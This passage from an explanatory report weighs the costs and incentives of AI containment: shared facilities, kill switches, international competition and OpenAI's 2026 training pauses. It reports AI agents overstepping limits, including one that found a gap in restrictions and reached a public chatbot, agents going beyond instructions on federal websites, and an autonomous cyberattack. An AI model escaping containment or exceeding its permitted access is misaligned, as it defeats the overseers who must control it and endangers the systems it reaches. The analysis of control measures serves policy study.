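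A shared facility spreads the cost among its users. IFP suggests government-owned centers with private partners, on the model of the American national laboratories. The plan would start with small prototypes that run finished models without training new ones. But companies sharing a facility might have to wait their turn, would need to protect their secrets from one another, and could all lose their models through a single flaw. They would also have to agree on who pays for upkeep.

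The weakest assumption in the example is that the container lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. Nobody can measure a particular container's effect on the chance of a disaster that has never happened. At these prices, society breaks even if the reduction is 0.2 points, while the company needs 4 points. A reduction of 0.1 points would make the container a bad investment for both. A container could even raise the risk if it gave a developer the confidence to build a more dangerous system.

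### Competition between countries

A national rule removes the disadvantage against domestic rivals but not against foreign ones. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports that the British government rejected calls for an AI kill switch, arguing that Britain would still be exposed to superintelligence built in the United States. American officials make a similar argument about China. According to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), Trump agreed to share information about AI dangers after meeting President Xi Jinping in September, but said that the US would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead and meant to stay there.

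This argument applies better to slowdowns than to containment. The British government is right that a switch in Britain can't stop a system in California, but containment protects a country against its own companies' mistakes whatever other countries do. Strong protection of the weights also makes it harder for a foreign rival to steal a model and catch up, so a government that wants to stay ahead has a selfish reason to pay for at least that part of containment.

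### What OpenAI did when containment was costly

OpenAI's behavior since July gives some evidence of how a company makes these choices under pressure. In August, ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported that the company had paused some training after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI then resumed some of the work with stronger controls, including an offline copy of the web for search tasks.

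On September 20, an agent in a search task found a gap in the restrictions and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI admitting that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. The company stopped that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. It said the pause would last until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further. Kahn (2026) concluded in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades made after July were insufficient.

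OpenAI announced the pause within hours of disclosing that it was reviewing other incidents, in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while gathering information from federal websites. Condon reports that OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops. The lasting restriction is on the training environment, where a loss of usefulness doesn't directly reduce sales.

Vermeer, the RAND scientist, doubts that companies will stop their systems when they should. He told Hall that "the incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch", even where one is trivial to build, because a shutdown hurts a company's competitive position and its operations. Colgan and colleagues likewise write that commercial incentives push companies to put advances ahead of safeguards.

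OpenAI's decision on June 27 to let a suspicious run continue fits this view. The September pause is evidence against it, because OpenAI stopped far more than the affected run after an escape much less damaging than July's. But by then lawmakers and the press were watching closely, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both called for a slowdown, so continuing could have harmed OpenAI more than stopping. A company whose failures stayed secret would not face the same pressure.

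Companies can also reduce the problem by making shutdown the default. OpenAI said in August that it was working on a system that would end an evaluation if the on-call staff didn't respond quickly to an alert. A tired engineer at night would then not have to decide to throw away an expensive run, because the run would stop unless somebody could justify continuing it.
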